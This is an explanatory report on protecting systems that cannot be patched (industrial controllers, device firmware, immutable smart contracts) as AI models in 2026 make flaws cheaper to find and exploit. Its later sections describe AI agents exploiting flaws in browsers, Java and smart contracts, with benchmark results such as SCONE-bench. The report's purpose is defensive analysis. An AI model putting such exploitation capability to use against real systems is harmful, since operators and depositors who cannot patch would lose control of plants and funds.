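# Protecting systems that cannot be patched after a jump in attack capability

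## How software flaws are found, fixed and left unfixed

Software security depends largely on fixing flaws after a program is released. Someone finds a flaw, the maker writes a fix, and the people who run the program install it. Some deployed systems can't be fixed this way, because nobody can change their code or nobody can change it soon enough. They include the software inside many small dedicated devices, the computers that run industrial machinery, and programs on a blockchain. Their owners have always carried some risk from this, and the risk grew when the AI models of 2026 made flaws easier to find and exploit. This section explains how fixing normally works, as a starting point for what defenders can still do for systems that will never receive a fix.

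### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program's design or code that lets someone compromise the program's security or functions. This is close to the definition used by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that takes advantage of the flaw. Exploiting a flaw can be much harder than finding it. A few lines of code may be enough for a simple flaw in a web application, but exploiting a memory error in a program written in C or C++ often requires close control over how the running program lays out its data.

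People look for flaws by reading code, by fuzzing (feeding a program odd inputs in bulk until one makes it misbehave) and by static analysis (checking the code for suspicious patterns without running it). CSET notes that most of the flaws found each year are variants of patterns that specialists already knew. A search that finds nothing doesn't necessarily mean that a program has no flaws. Computer scientists have shown that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it contains an exploitable state. An old program may therefore have no known flaws only because nobody has searched it hard.

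A patch is a change to installed software that corrects a problem or adds a capability. In *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) point out that only a patch or a newer version removes a vulnerability completely while keeping all the program's functions. Other measures either shield the flaw without removing it or disable some of the program's features. A patch can also fail if a hurried programmer blocks only the known exploit and leaves the underlying cause, so that a slightly different attack still works.

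The term "zero-day" has two meanings. NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* defines it as an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability. Google's threat researchers use it for a flaw that attackers exploited before the maker had released a patch, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. The two meanings nearly coincide for well-maintained software, but they differ when no patch will ever arrive. Under NIST's definition, the flaw stops being a zero-day once it becomes known, while under Google's it remains one for as long as the system runs.

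In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days, by Google's definition, that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They read the figures as a sign of levelling off. All the flaws in the 2025 count now have patches (Tarre, 2026, *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks*), so the count describes products whose makers still issue fixes. It provides little information about systems nobody repairs, and it ends before the AI models of 2026.

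### The repair chain

After a flaw is discovered, different people must take several steps before it is gone from a working machine. In *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated vulnerability disclosure since 1988, distinguishes five roles: a finder, a reporter, the vendor (the software's maker), a coordinator who can mediate between the others, and the deployer, who runs the software. The following chain combines the paper's phases with the installation steps that Souppaya and Scarfone describe.

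| Step | Who must act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finder | Finds the flaw, by hand or with automated tools |
| Report | Reporter, often the same person as the finder | Tells the maker or, if necessary, a coordinator |
| Fix | Maker | Confirms the flaw, ranks it against other work, writes and tests a patch |
| Distribution | Maker, often with the finder and a coordinator | Publishes an advisory and supplies the patch |
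| Testing | Deployer | Checks that the patch is genuine and tries it on a few machines |
| Installation | Deployer | Installs the patch, restarts what needs restarting, confirms that it took effect |

The deployer usually gets involved late and then has to hurry. Souppaya and Scarfone observe that the risk usually rises once a flaw becomes public, because attackers are more likely to build exploits for it. Installing the patch immediately gives attackers less time but may break something, while testing it first lowers that risk but leaves the flaw open for longer. Their compromise is a phased rollout, in which a few "canary" machines receive the patch before the rest. The trial can run for weeks in routine work, or for as little as a few minutes in an emergency.

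Patching takes longer on neglected systems, because a new patch may depend on older ones that the deployer skipped. Even after a patch is installed, restoring a backup or doing a factory reset can bring the old flaw back.

Many organisations cannot keep up with patching. According to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026), the telecoms company Verizon attributed 31% of the security incidents in its latest annual study to exploited vulnerabilities, against 13% to stolen passwords. Organisations had fully remedied only 26% of critical vulnerabilities. Figures like these mostly concern unpatched systems, where a fix exists but the deployer has not installed it. Money, staff and better tools can shrink that backlog, but they do much less for unpatchable systems, where issuing and installing a fix in the normal way is impossible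 or far too slow.

### Firmware in embedded devices

An embedded device is a computer built into a larger object to do one job. Home routers, electricity meters and the protective relays that cut the current when a power line faults all contain embedded devices. Firmware is the software that the manufacturer puts into an embedded device to operate its hardware.

These devices tend to stay in use as long as the equipment around them. In industrial settings, that is typically 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for ordinary office technology, according to another NIST guide, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023).

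Replacing firmware requires a maker who still builds new versions for that exact hardware, and a device able to receive them. Some devices have no update function. Others lack the memory for added protections, or sit in places that a technician can reach only after a long journey.

### Programmable logic controllers in a plant

Operational technology (OT) refers to computers that monitor or control physical processes, while information technology (IT) handles documents, payments and similar data. Much of OT relies on the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that runs a repeating loop. Sensors report a measurement, such as the pressure in a pipe. The PLC compares it with a target value, works out a correction and sends a command to a valve or motor. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

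A PLC contains two layers of code. The plant's engineers write the control program and can change it, but they generally cannot change the manufacturer's firmware that runs underneath. If the firmware has a flaw, they depend on the manufacturer to fix it, and the manufacturer is sometimes the only company that can service the equipment.

Even when a corrected version exists, installing it takes planning and testing, as Stouffer and colleagues describe. Many plants run continuously, so operators must schedule a stoppage days or weeks ahead. Both the manufacturer and the plant need to test the update thoroughly, and some systems must be formally validated again afterwards. Restarting a machine, the usual remedy in an office, may not be an option. Operators can also lose the manufacturer's support if they install third-party security software without its approval.

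Unfixed flaws mattered less when control systems stood alone and ran on specialised hardware. Plants have since connected these systems to ordinary networks for remote access and business reporting, so attackers can reach them without going near the site.

### Smart contracts on a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger with identical copies on many independent computers. Bitcoin's ledger mainly records payments. Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain by market value, also stores and runs programs called smart contracts. A contract consists of code and data at a fixed address, and it can hold money. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, uses the computer scientist Nick Szabo's comparison of a contract to a vending machine, in which the right inputs guarantee a certain output without a shopkeeper. Lending markets, exchanges and digital dollars run on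 these programs.

A developer puts a contract on the chain by translating its source code into bytecode, the instructions that Ethereum's virtual machine executes, and sending it to the network in a transaction, for a fee. Anyone can then use the contract by sending a transaction that calls one of its functions. One of the network's computers places the transaction in a new block. The others run the same bytecode on the same data, check that they reach the same result, and update their copies of the ledger. The sender pays for each step of computation.

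This checking also prevents anyone from changing the code alone. An operator who altered a contract on one machine would get a different result from everybody else, and the rest of the network would reject it. According to *UPC Sentinel* (2025), a study of upgradeable contracts, nobody can change the bytecode of a deployed contract, and Ethereum has no native mechanism for maintaining one. Completed transactions are also final, so a theft stands unless the people who run the chain agree to make an exception.

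The rigidity is deliberate, because it assures users who have read the code that no company can rewrite the rules after they have paid in. But it also means that a vulnerable contract may be impossible to fix, as Ethereum's own guide *Upgrading smart contracts* acknowledges. By default nobody can delete a contract, and it keeps accepting calls for as long as the chain runs, even if the company that developed it no longer exists.

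Some contracts can be paused or changed after deployment because their developers built in that ability beforehand. According to *Decentralization Paradox* (2022), a study of Ethereum tokens, the person who deploys a contract receives no privilege over it by default. The developer must write any owner or administrator role into the code. Whoever holds the admin key, a cryptographic key that controls the contract, can pause it, replace its working code or change its settings, depending on the contract. The owner of the contract behind Tether's dollar token can also create new tokens at will.

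In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) looked at the 500 Ethereum contracts with the largest balances of ether, the chain's own currency. They found that at least 70 were under an admin key, and that these held about 2.5 million ether in total. They were studying the danger that a future quantum computer could steal the keys, so they labelled the remaining contracts, which have no key to steal, immutable and safe. However, the developers of a contract without a key also have no way to correct it.

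The figure could be too high or too low. Babbush and colleagues identified the contracts from standard messages that administrative changes leave in the public record, so they could have missed contracts that use a custom scheme. They could also have counted contracts whose owner cannot pause or repair them, because one of those messages records only a change of owner.

### When nobody can change the code

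The repair process assumes that someone can change the code. When no one can, the early steps still work. Someone can find a flaw in an immutable contract and may even reach its developers, who can write a correct version within a day. But that version is a new program at a new address, and no one can install it in place of the old one, which keeps running with the money still in it. With a PLC, the obstacle is usually delay or the maker's absence, but the flawed code also keeps running in the meantime.

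An advisory ordinarily helps because deployers can act on it. But the *CERT Guide to CVD*, CERT/CC's handbook on coordinated disclosure, warns that if deployers have no recourse, knowledge of vulnerabilities can increase the attackers' advantage.

Retroactive hardening means making an already deployed system harder to attack without a corrected version from its maker. Parts of this are standard practice. Souppaya and Scarfone tell organisations to plan for "unpatchable assets" as a separate category, to protect them with several measures, chiefly isolation, and to review periodically whether each one is still worth the cost of keeping.

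Defenders have five main responses. Shielding puts a filter, network barrier or other protection around the flawed device so that hostile traffic does not reach the flaw. Pausing halts some or all of a contract's functions while its operators work out what to do. Upgradeability is a design in which users call a fixed address that passes their calls on to replaceable code. Migration moves users, data and money to a new system and retires the old one. In a rescue by outsiders, people who do not control the system repair it or move its assets to safety before a thief takes them.

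A defender's choice among these measures depends heavily on decisions made before the flaw was discovered. A contract can be paused or upgraded only if its developers built in those functions before deployment, and both usually depend on an admin key. Shielding suits a controller in a plant because the plant owns the surrounding network, but a public contract accepts calls from anyone. If a contract has no admin key and no built-in pause, the remaining options are migration, which requires every user to cooperate, and rescue, which requires a capable stranger to act before a thief does.

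## What makes a system unpatchable

A system is unpatchable if nobody can fix its flaw in time, or at all, by the normal route of issuing and installing a patch. Examples include a controller with a fault in its circuitry and a smart contract whose developers gave up the key needed to change it. A defender's other options depend largely on why no patch will arrive.

### Unpatchable, unpatched and unsupported

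A system is unpatched if its owner has not installed an available fix, and unsupported if its maker no longer issues fixes. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), which the US government's cyber defence agency, CISA, wrote with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, covers edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls between an organisation's network and the internet. It defines them as unsupported once their manufacturer has stopped monitoring them for defects and supplying patches.

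A system can be any one of these without being the others. Rockwell Automation, an American maker of PLCs, still supports several controllers that have a flaw it cannot patch. An old router may be unsupported yet have every patch its maker issued, in which case the problem begins when someone finds a new flaw. CISA therefore advises owners who cannot replace an unsupported device at once to at least install the last supported version.

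Strictly, "unpatchable" describes a particular flaw rather than a whole system. A controller can have a flaw that no firmware update can fix, even if updates can fix most of its other flaws.

NIST's patching guide, by Souppaya and Scarfone, uses "unpatchable" for systems that an organisation cannot easily patch, including machines that must run for long periods without a stop. That definition works for planning maintenance, but "easily" leaves a lot to judgement. A sharper test is to ask who could change which part of the system, at what cost, and how fast. A system is unpatchable if nobody could change it, or if the change would come too late to matter.

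### A flaw in the hardware

When a computer starts, it should check that nobody has tampered with its software before running it. The check needs a starting point that an attacker cannot alter, called a root of trust, so manufacturers build it into the hardware. Siemens' *Missing Immutable Root of Trust in S7-1500 CPU devices* (2023) explains that a widely used family of the company's PLCs lacks one. Someone with physical access to such a controller could replace its startup software, and the controller would run the replacement. The security firm Red Balloon disclosed the flaw, which affects more than 120 models, according to Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities in Siemens PLC devices*.

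Siemens plans no fix for the affected models. It tells owners to keep the controllers in locked cabinets and let only trusted staff near them. Only replacing the controller removes the flaw. By June 2024, Siemens had released new hardware versions of 26 models, with a new startup check, and was still working on others.

The flaw's severity score is only 4.6 out of 10 because the attacker needs physical access to the device. Faster ways of finding flaws give little help to someone who still has to get into the building and open the cabinet. So a flaw can be unpatchable and still be a low priority for a plant.

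### A flaw in the design

Some flaws are part of a system's intended design. Rockwell's software for programming its Logix controllers uses a secret key to verify that both ends of the connection are Rockwell products. Three groups of researchers independently found that an outsider could discover the key, a flaw rated 10 out of 10 for severity. Anyone with the key and network access to a controller could impersonate Rockwell's software and change the controller's settings or program.

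CISA's *Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers (Update A)* (2021) reports Rockwell's conclusion that no patch can mitigate the flaw. Rockwell Automation's *Authentication Bypass Vulnerability Found in Logix Controllers* (2021), last revised in March 2026, still lists it as uncorrected. Rockwell doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that the design software and the controllers rely on the same check. Corrected software might no longer be able to communicate with controllers already in the field, and any controller that still accepted the old key would remain vulnerable.

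What Rockwell offers instead depends on the model:

- On nearly every affected controller, the owner can turn a physical switch to "Run", which blocks unauthorised changes. The price is a trip to the cabinet whenever the engineers want to change the program themselves.
- Some newer controllers can use CIP Security, a protected form of the same network protocol that relies on certificates or keys the owner manages. Other models need an extra communication module or a separate box placed in front of the controller.
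- For more than a dozen other models and versions, the switch is the only specific measure.
- For one product, SoftLogix 5800, Rockwell has no additional measure at all and refers owners to its general guide on network design.

Rockwell also states that CIP Security remediates the flaw when a plant deploys it properly, so "unpatchable" is slightly too strong for the newer models. One version of the ControlLogix 5580 can gain the feature through a firmware update, but the plant must then set up the protection on each connection. A plant that skips this step remains as exposed as before.

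In 2021 CISA knew of no public exploit for the flaw. In March 2026 it added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, according to the security company Forescout. An ordinary flaw would have had a patch for most of those five years.

The protocol engineers use to program Siemens controllers originally had neither encryption nor authentication, as Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) describe in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*. In 2014 Siemens added both through a firmware update, but the update did not work on the older S7-300 line. Siemens had no way to fix the design flaw in those controllers, so they still accept forged commands.

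### A maker who has stopped

*When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas et al., 2026) examines phone apps that control household devices and have been abandoned by their makers. One example is a smart-home app for plugs and appliances, which has been installed more than 5,000 times. Its maker released it in April 2019 and last updated it in April 2020. The app contains a third-party code library with two critical flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the phone. Corrected versions of the library had existed since July 2019, nine months before the app's last update, but only the maker could put one into the app, and it never did.

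The maker also did not announce an end of support or remove the app from the store, so a careful user would have found no end date to check. Kang and colleagues warn that abandonment also creates new weaknesses even when the code stays the same. An app may keep sending data to a domain its maker has let lapse, and whoever registers the domain next could receive the household's data.

A company that has ended support for a product may still be able to patch it. Rockwell discontinued its MicroLogix 1100 controller in April 2022, and Forescout expects no further patches for it, but Rockwell could still write one because it has the engineers and the source code. If the maker has gone bankrupt, there may be nobody left to ask for a patch.

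When a system loses support, the standard response is to replace it, but this is slow even when a government orders it. A 2026 CISA directive gave US federal civilian agencies three months to list their unsupported edge devices and a year to replace those already past their end-of-support dates, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*.

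### A change that would take too long

Rules or operating schedules can prevent a fix from being installed even when the manufacturer can write one and everyone wants it. Where human safety is at stake, as in highly regulated industries, the manufacturer may require customers to wait until it completes testing and certification. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that a customer who installs the patch before then may void the warranty and lose future support.

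Medical equipment is the usual example of a system that cannot be patched. Hospital infusion pumps, scanners and patient monitors may run firmware that nobody has updated since certification, sometimes for a decade or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source is the Tip of the Iceberg*. The article is sponsored and has no survey behind this claim, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Industrial plants have to fit updates around continuous operation and repeated testing. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, also reports a lack of patching tools suited to operational technology (OT).

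Faster attackers can make a system unpatchable even when nothing in the system has changed. Suppose a plant can restart a machine to install patches only during a monthly maintenance outage. If attackers need six months to turn a newly published flaw into a working exploit, the plant can patch the machine in time. If they need two days, the machine may be exposed for most of a month, and until the outage its owner is no better off than if no patch existed.

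### Nobody holds the power to change it

A contract can be immutable for two reasons. Its developer may never have written an owner role into the code, or the owner may have given up the role later, usually by sending a transaction that replaces the owner's address with one nobody controls. Blockchain users call this renouncing the contract, and developers do it to reassure depositors. It is permanent because only the owner could have reversed it.

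More money and effort would eventually solve most of the other cases, if only by buying a new controller, but would not restore a renounced key. The people who run the blockchain could still make an exception.

The effect of renouncing ownership also depends on which powers the owner gave up. A key that could only adjust fees could never repair the code, so defenders lose little when the owner renounces it. An owner may renounce one role while a different key still controls the replaceable code behind the contract's fixed address. A contract announced as "renounced" may therefore still be repairable, and someone has to check each role separately to find out.

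### One test for all five

| Case | Who could remove the flaw | What they would have to change | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens S7-1500 startup check | Siemens, then the plant | The controller itself | New hardware and a stoppage | When a new version exists and the plant can stop |
| Rockwell Logix key | Rockwell, then the plant | How software and controller recognise each other | Reconfiguration, added equipment or a new controller, depending on the model | Quick for the switch, much slower for the rest |
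| Abandoned smart-home app | Only its maker | One outdated library | Small, for a maker who still exists | Never, unless the maker returns |
| Certified or always-running machine | The manufacturer, then the operator | The firmware | Testing, approval and lost production | The next permitted outage |
| Renounced contract | Nobody | The contract's code | No payment is enough | Never |

The article in Infosecurity Magazine roughly estimates that software takes hours to repair, firmware weeks to months, and a protocol years, while a chip can never be repaired. These estimates apply only when makers and owners act. Many owners don't, and water utilities in the American Midwest have left available patches uninstalled for a long time.

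### Patchable, but never patched

In late July 2026, attackers tampered with control systems at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota and shut down the water plant's controls in the town of Braham. Utilities in several other states reported similar incidents. The FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency named two Rockwell product lines, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, as targets.

On August 3, Forescout queried Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 4,407 Rockwell controllers that anyone could reach through the protocol engineers use to configure them. About 65% were in the United States, and half were MicroLogix 1400s. Forescout then checked the 22 controllers in cities the attackers had targeted. Judging by their firmware versions, 19 were vulnerable to a memory error that could stop a controller from answering network commands and might let an attacker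 run code on it.

Rockwell had fixed that error in December 2017, according to Trend Micro's *Potentially Serious Vulnerability Patched in Rockwell Automation’s MicroLogix 1400 PLC*. Owners could also avoid it without new firmware. CISA's *Rockwell Automation Allen-Bradley MicroLogix 1400 Controllers* repeats Rockwell's advice to switch off Modbus TCP, the network protocol involved, wherever a plant doesn't need it.

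The figure of 19 in 22 is weaker than it looks. Forescout matched only firmware versions and could not confirm that Modbus TCP was switched on or that the attackers had compromised any of these controllers. Fifteen of the 22 were in the city of Eagan, with neighbouring network addresses and similar serial numbers, so they probably belong to a single owner. Only three of the 22 were not vulnerable to the flaw, so at least 12 of the 19 come from this group. The figure may therefore largely reflect one organisation's maintenance habits.

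The attackers probably did not need the flaw either. Forescout notes that they could have caused the reported effects without exploiting any known vulnerability. Rockwell Automation (2026) reports that they changed network addresses and set passwords on controllers that had none, and it links no software flaw to the attacks. If that is how they worked, installing the 2017 patch on all 19 controllers would not have stopped them, but disconnecting the controllers from the public internet would have.

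The owner of such a controller should not call it unpatchable. A tested fix exists, and installing it requires only a site visit and a short interruption, which is far cheaper than replacing the controller. Calling the controller unpatchable would obscure the cheapest remedy and excuse the delay. Everyone else has more reason to use the term, because Rockwell, a mobile phone carrier or a state agency cannot install firmware on a town's water controller. After more than eight years, they have little reason to expect that the owner will do it next month. They have to plan as if the flaw were permanent, for example by helping the town take the controller off the public internet.

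Some owners may not know that their systems are vulnerable. Rodda and Mavroudis found that Rockwell was still offering for download a MicroLogix 1400 version with a flaw that it had corrected in 2021, apparently without having issued a security warning. Rockwell's 2026 hardening advice tells owners of Series B units to install version 21.002 or later, but 21.002 is the last version with the 2017 flaw. The same notice recommends the latest available firmware, but an owner who installs only the minimum version will still have that flaw.

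Two controllers sold as "MicroLogix 1400" can also differ in whether they can be patched, and an inventory that records only the product name won't show the difference. The December 2017 fix is for Series B and C hardware. For a different flaw in the same product, Rockwell Automation provides no direct mitigation for Series A. Every Series A controller that Rodda and Mavroudis found appeared open to a flaw that could let an attacker run code.

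### How many such devices there are

Nobody appears to have counted all the devices that cannot be patched. Researchers have instead counted related groups, such as exposed industrial controllers, device models past their end of support, and abandoned apps.

Rodda and Mavroudis searched Shodan for 15 industrial protocols and found 68,243 OT devices on the public internet. About 1,200 were MicroLogix 1400s still open to the 2017 flaw. The method relies on what each device reports about itself. It misses devices that use unusual ports or do not identify themselves, and it counts some decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. It also leaves out controllers behind firewalls, which are probably the great majority. A fix exists for the 1,200 MicroLogix 1400s, so they are unpatched rather than unpatchable.

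In Forescout's older Shodan data, the number of Rockwell controllers reachable from the internet fell by 47%, from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026. This doesn't show that anyone patched the controllers, because owners may have moved them behind a firewall. Small changes in these counts mean little, because different scanners get different totals. Cheek (2026) noted in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* that the scanning company Censys reported 4,148 exposed Rockwell hosts at about the time Forescout found 4,407.

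*Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a Japanese service that checks household and small-office devices for security risks. Of the 106 models that could be identified among the risky devices, 42 were past their end of support. These were storage units, routers and web cameras that went on sale between 2007 and 2016. Users dealt with this risk at a high rate once the service told them about it. But people who use such a service are probably more careful than average, so the rate elsewhere is likely to be lower.

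Kang and colleagues studied a much larger set of 61,500 Android apps for connected devices. They counted an app as abandoned if Google's store no longer offered it or if it had gone two years without an update. Of these apps, 73.6% contained libraries with publicly reported vulnerabilities. A hand check of 100 apps that their classifier had labelled as device apps found that 33 were not. The researchers argue that such errors lower the measured risk, if anything, because the misclassified apps should be no more vulnerable than the rest. This assumption is plausible, but they did not test it. Also, an app that contains a vulnerable library is not always open to attack, since it may never use the flawed part.

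The most direct figure for devices in use comes from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, cited by Kang and colleagues, which found more than 2 million end-of-life devices still running. Nearly 300,000 of them were running five years after their makers had abandoned the companion apps. The Infosecurity Magazine article attributes over 40% of the vulnerabilities exploited in 2025 to end-of-life products, but it gives no source.

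Unpatchable systems are easier to count on Ethereum in principle, because every contract's code is public. Babbush and colleagues counted admin keys there, but their count doesn't show how many of the remaining large contracts nobody can repair.

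## What a jump in attack capability is, and whether one has happened

A jump in attack capability happens when the money, time or skill needed to find or exploit flaws falls faster than defenders can adapt. Finding flaws can become easier, turning a flaw into a working attack can become easier, and either ability can spread to people who did not have it before. These changes don't have to happen together.

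The strongest evidence from 2026 shows that vulnerabilities have become cheaper to find. They have also become much cheaper to exploit in browsers, server software and smart contracts, but a test on an industrial controller in September 2026 still required constant help from an expert. It is much less clear how many attackers are using the new abilities.

A jump in attack capability changes how soon someone finds latent flaws, meaning flaws that are present in deployed code but not yet known to the people concerned. It creates no new flaws, since a contract deployed in 2021 still runs the same code with the same mistakes. For software with an active maker, earlier discovery may be good in the long run. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, argues in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that software makers left decades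 of flaws in place because looking for them cost too much, and that each one found and fixed is gone for good. This argument does not apply to unpatchable systems, where a flaw can remain after it is found.

The definition compares attackers with defenders, so the same tool can be a jump for a laboratory that updates its control software every few years but not for a company that can install a patch overnight.

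### Cheaper discovery

EPICS is software for running large scientific machines such as particle accelerators and fusion experiments. *Long-Hidden Flaws Patched in EPICS Research Facility Control Software* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that CISA disclosed four flaws in EPICS's core code in October 2026, one of them critical because it could let an attacker run code at a research facility. The flaws were 14.5 to 31.5 years old. Cipher, an autonomous research system built by Causal Security, found them in three hours and 49 minutes.

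That timing comes from Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026). Krell adds that Cipher started with no knowledge of EPICS. A researcher used to need months to find a handful of flaws in unfamiliar software, so attackers and defenders both concentrated on well-known products. This gave obscure software some protection, which it loses when finding flaws takes little effort.

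A flaw's age doesn't show that it was hard to find. A flaw can survive for 31 years because it is subtle or because nobody looked, and few security researchers had much reason to study accelerator software. The figure of under four hours describes one successful search, and it is unclear how many other programs Cipher examined without finding anything.

A flaw in computer firmware is better evidence, because people had searched the code around it. EDK II is open-source code that most hardware makers use to build the firmware that runs first when a computer is switched on. Researchers published nine flaws in its networking package in January 2024, but an older one was not found until 2026. Google's firmware team found it that May with a system built on its Gemini models, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it separately in early September, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic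 AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). An attacker who can reach a machine while it loads its operating system over a network could use the flaw to run code before the operating system starts.

Two independent discoveries within about four months suggest that others with similar tools could have found the flaw too. The networking package had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. Anthropic's model found the flaw and wrote a fix. The EDK II project published its advisory in October, but hardware makers were still delivering the corrected firmware in December, one computer model at a time.

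Java, the programming language behind much business software, got its fix far more quickly. On 17 November 2026 the security company Calif disclosed a memory error in the most widely used version of the program that runs Java code. An attacker could use the error to take over some servers without a password. According to Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026), the researcher Quang Luong found the flaw in about an hour and developed a first working exploit in two more, with AI use costing less than $200 in total. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber.

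The hour of searching does not include the time Luong had spent months earlier studying the Android Runtime, a related system on phones, for a different exploit. Calif itself describes the best hacker as a "centaur", part human and part AI. The finding shows that an expert with a good model can now work very fast, but not that anyone could have done the same.

Java's defenders largely kept pace. Calif told Oracle, which maintains Java, about the flaw a month before publication, and government agencies and large technology companies helped coordinate fixes. Oracle released its patch on the day of disclosure, and nobody had reported an attack when *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) covered the story that evening. But *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reported that CISA had told organisations to look for copies of Java bundled inside other companies'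 products. A copy inside a product whose maker has gone out of business will probably never get the patch.

The best-known evidence came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but decided not to release to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws without human guidance. Anthropic said that many were ten or twenty years old and that the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw, since patched, in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Another system, built by the company AISLE, found all 12 flaws that the maintainers of OpenSSL, a heavily audited encryption library, disclosed in January 2026.

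Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical infrastructure could use it only for defensive work. This head start does little for systems that cannot be patched, because the partners can find the flaws but not remove them.

Even makers who can issue fixes have had trouble keeping up. HackerOne, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws, stopped taking new reports for one of its open-source programmes in April 2026 because AI-generated reports, some genuine and some poor, had overwhelmed the people who sort reports and fix flaws. British officials have advised organisations to prepare for a "patch wave".

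### Cheaper exploitation

An attacker must exploit a flaw as well as know about it, so tests of exploitation also matter. When Anthropic had its models attack flaws in part of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times in several hundred attempts, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice.

Smart contracts allow a more direct measurement, because researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood at a past moment, let a model attack the copy, and count the money it would have stolen. Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a test of this kind, SCONE-bench, in December 2025. It contains 405 contracts that real attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025, on Ethereum and two compatible chains. For each contract, an AI agent received the source code, programming tools and a private copy of the chain, and had 60 minutes to write an exploit that increased its own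 balance by a set minimum.

Ten models together solved 207 of the 405 cases and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some of the real thefts happened before the models' training data ended, so a model might have read about them. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers robbed after the training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together solved 19 of them, worth up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, AI agents could solve about 2% of such cases, worth around $5,000.

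The dollar figure depends heavily on two contracts, which made up 92% of it. The other 17 were worth less than $400,000 altogether. Xiao and colleagues also estimated that the models' takings had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, but that estimate has the same weakness. The rise from 2% to 56% of cases is more reliable, although each model got eight attempts at each contract and needed only one to succeed.

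A real attacker doesn't know in advance which contracts have flaws. To estimate the cost of searching for them, Xiao and colleagues ran two of the models on 2,849 recently launched token contracts with no known flaws, again on a private copy of the chain. Both models found the same two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 each.

The study's most important result is probably that the search barely paid for itself. At about one hit per 1,400 contracts, an attacker breaks even when the average hit is worth $1,738. CERT-EU estimates that each new generation of models has cut the cost of equivalent analysis roughly tenfold. One such cut would lower the break-even point to about $174. Many old contracts have been protected because they hold too little to interest a skilled human, and they lose that protection as searches get cheaper.

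However, the scan covered new tokens, not the long-lived contracts that hold most of the money. Years of scrutiny by auditors and thieves may have already removed the easy flaws from those contracts, so a scan of them could have a lower hit rate.

Later tests gave very different scores:

| Test | What the agent faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, December 2025 | 34 real thefts from after the models' training | Three models together solved 19 |
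| EVMbench, February 2026 | Selected flaws from past audit contests | Best agent exploited 72.2% |
| Re-evaluation of EVMbench, March 2026 | 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, with no hints | No success in 110 pairings of agent and theft |
| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 200 past thefts, with the flaw's type and location supplied | Best agent recovered 43.7% of the real attackers' profit, on average |

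OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released EVMbench and concluded that finding flaws was the main difficulty and exploiting them was easier. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) disagree in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. The best agent they tested detected 65% of the flaws behind 22 recent thefts, but none of the agents turned a flaw into a profitable attack.

The gap between the re-evaluation's result and SCONE-bench's is hard to attribute to the models, since both teams had access to Claude Opus 4.5, but the set-ups differed a lot. The SCONE-bench agents got repeated attempts, a large starting balance and a tool for finding the best trades. The agents in the re-evaluation had to collect data from the chain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. An attacker who has built good tools can reuse them, so SCONE-bench may be closer to what a prepared thief could do.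 The re-evaluation is a better guide to what a newcomer could do by pointing a model at a contract. All the models in the re-evaluation date from before the end of February 2026, so none belongs to the generation of Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Cyber.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on both attacking and repairing contracts. The strongest agent overall, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, cost $2.39 per exploit case. Its patches stopped the original attack in 47.9% of cases, but legitimate transactions also kept working in only 23.4%. Another agent, running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked 98.9% of the attacks but kept the contract working in only 1.1% of cases, so its patches were nearly useless.

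Of the 541 thefts that Huang and colleagues collected, only 153 involved a contract behind a proxy, a fixed address that passes calls to replaceable code. The contracts in the other 388 thefts could not be patched.

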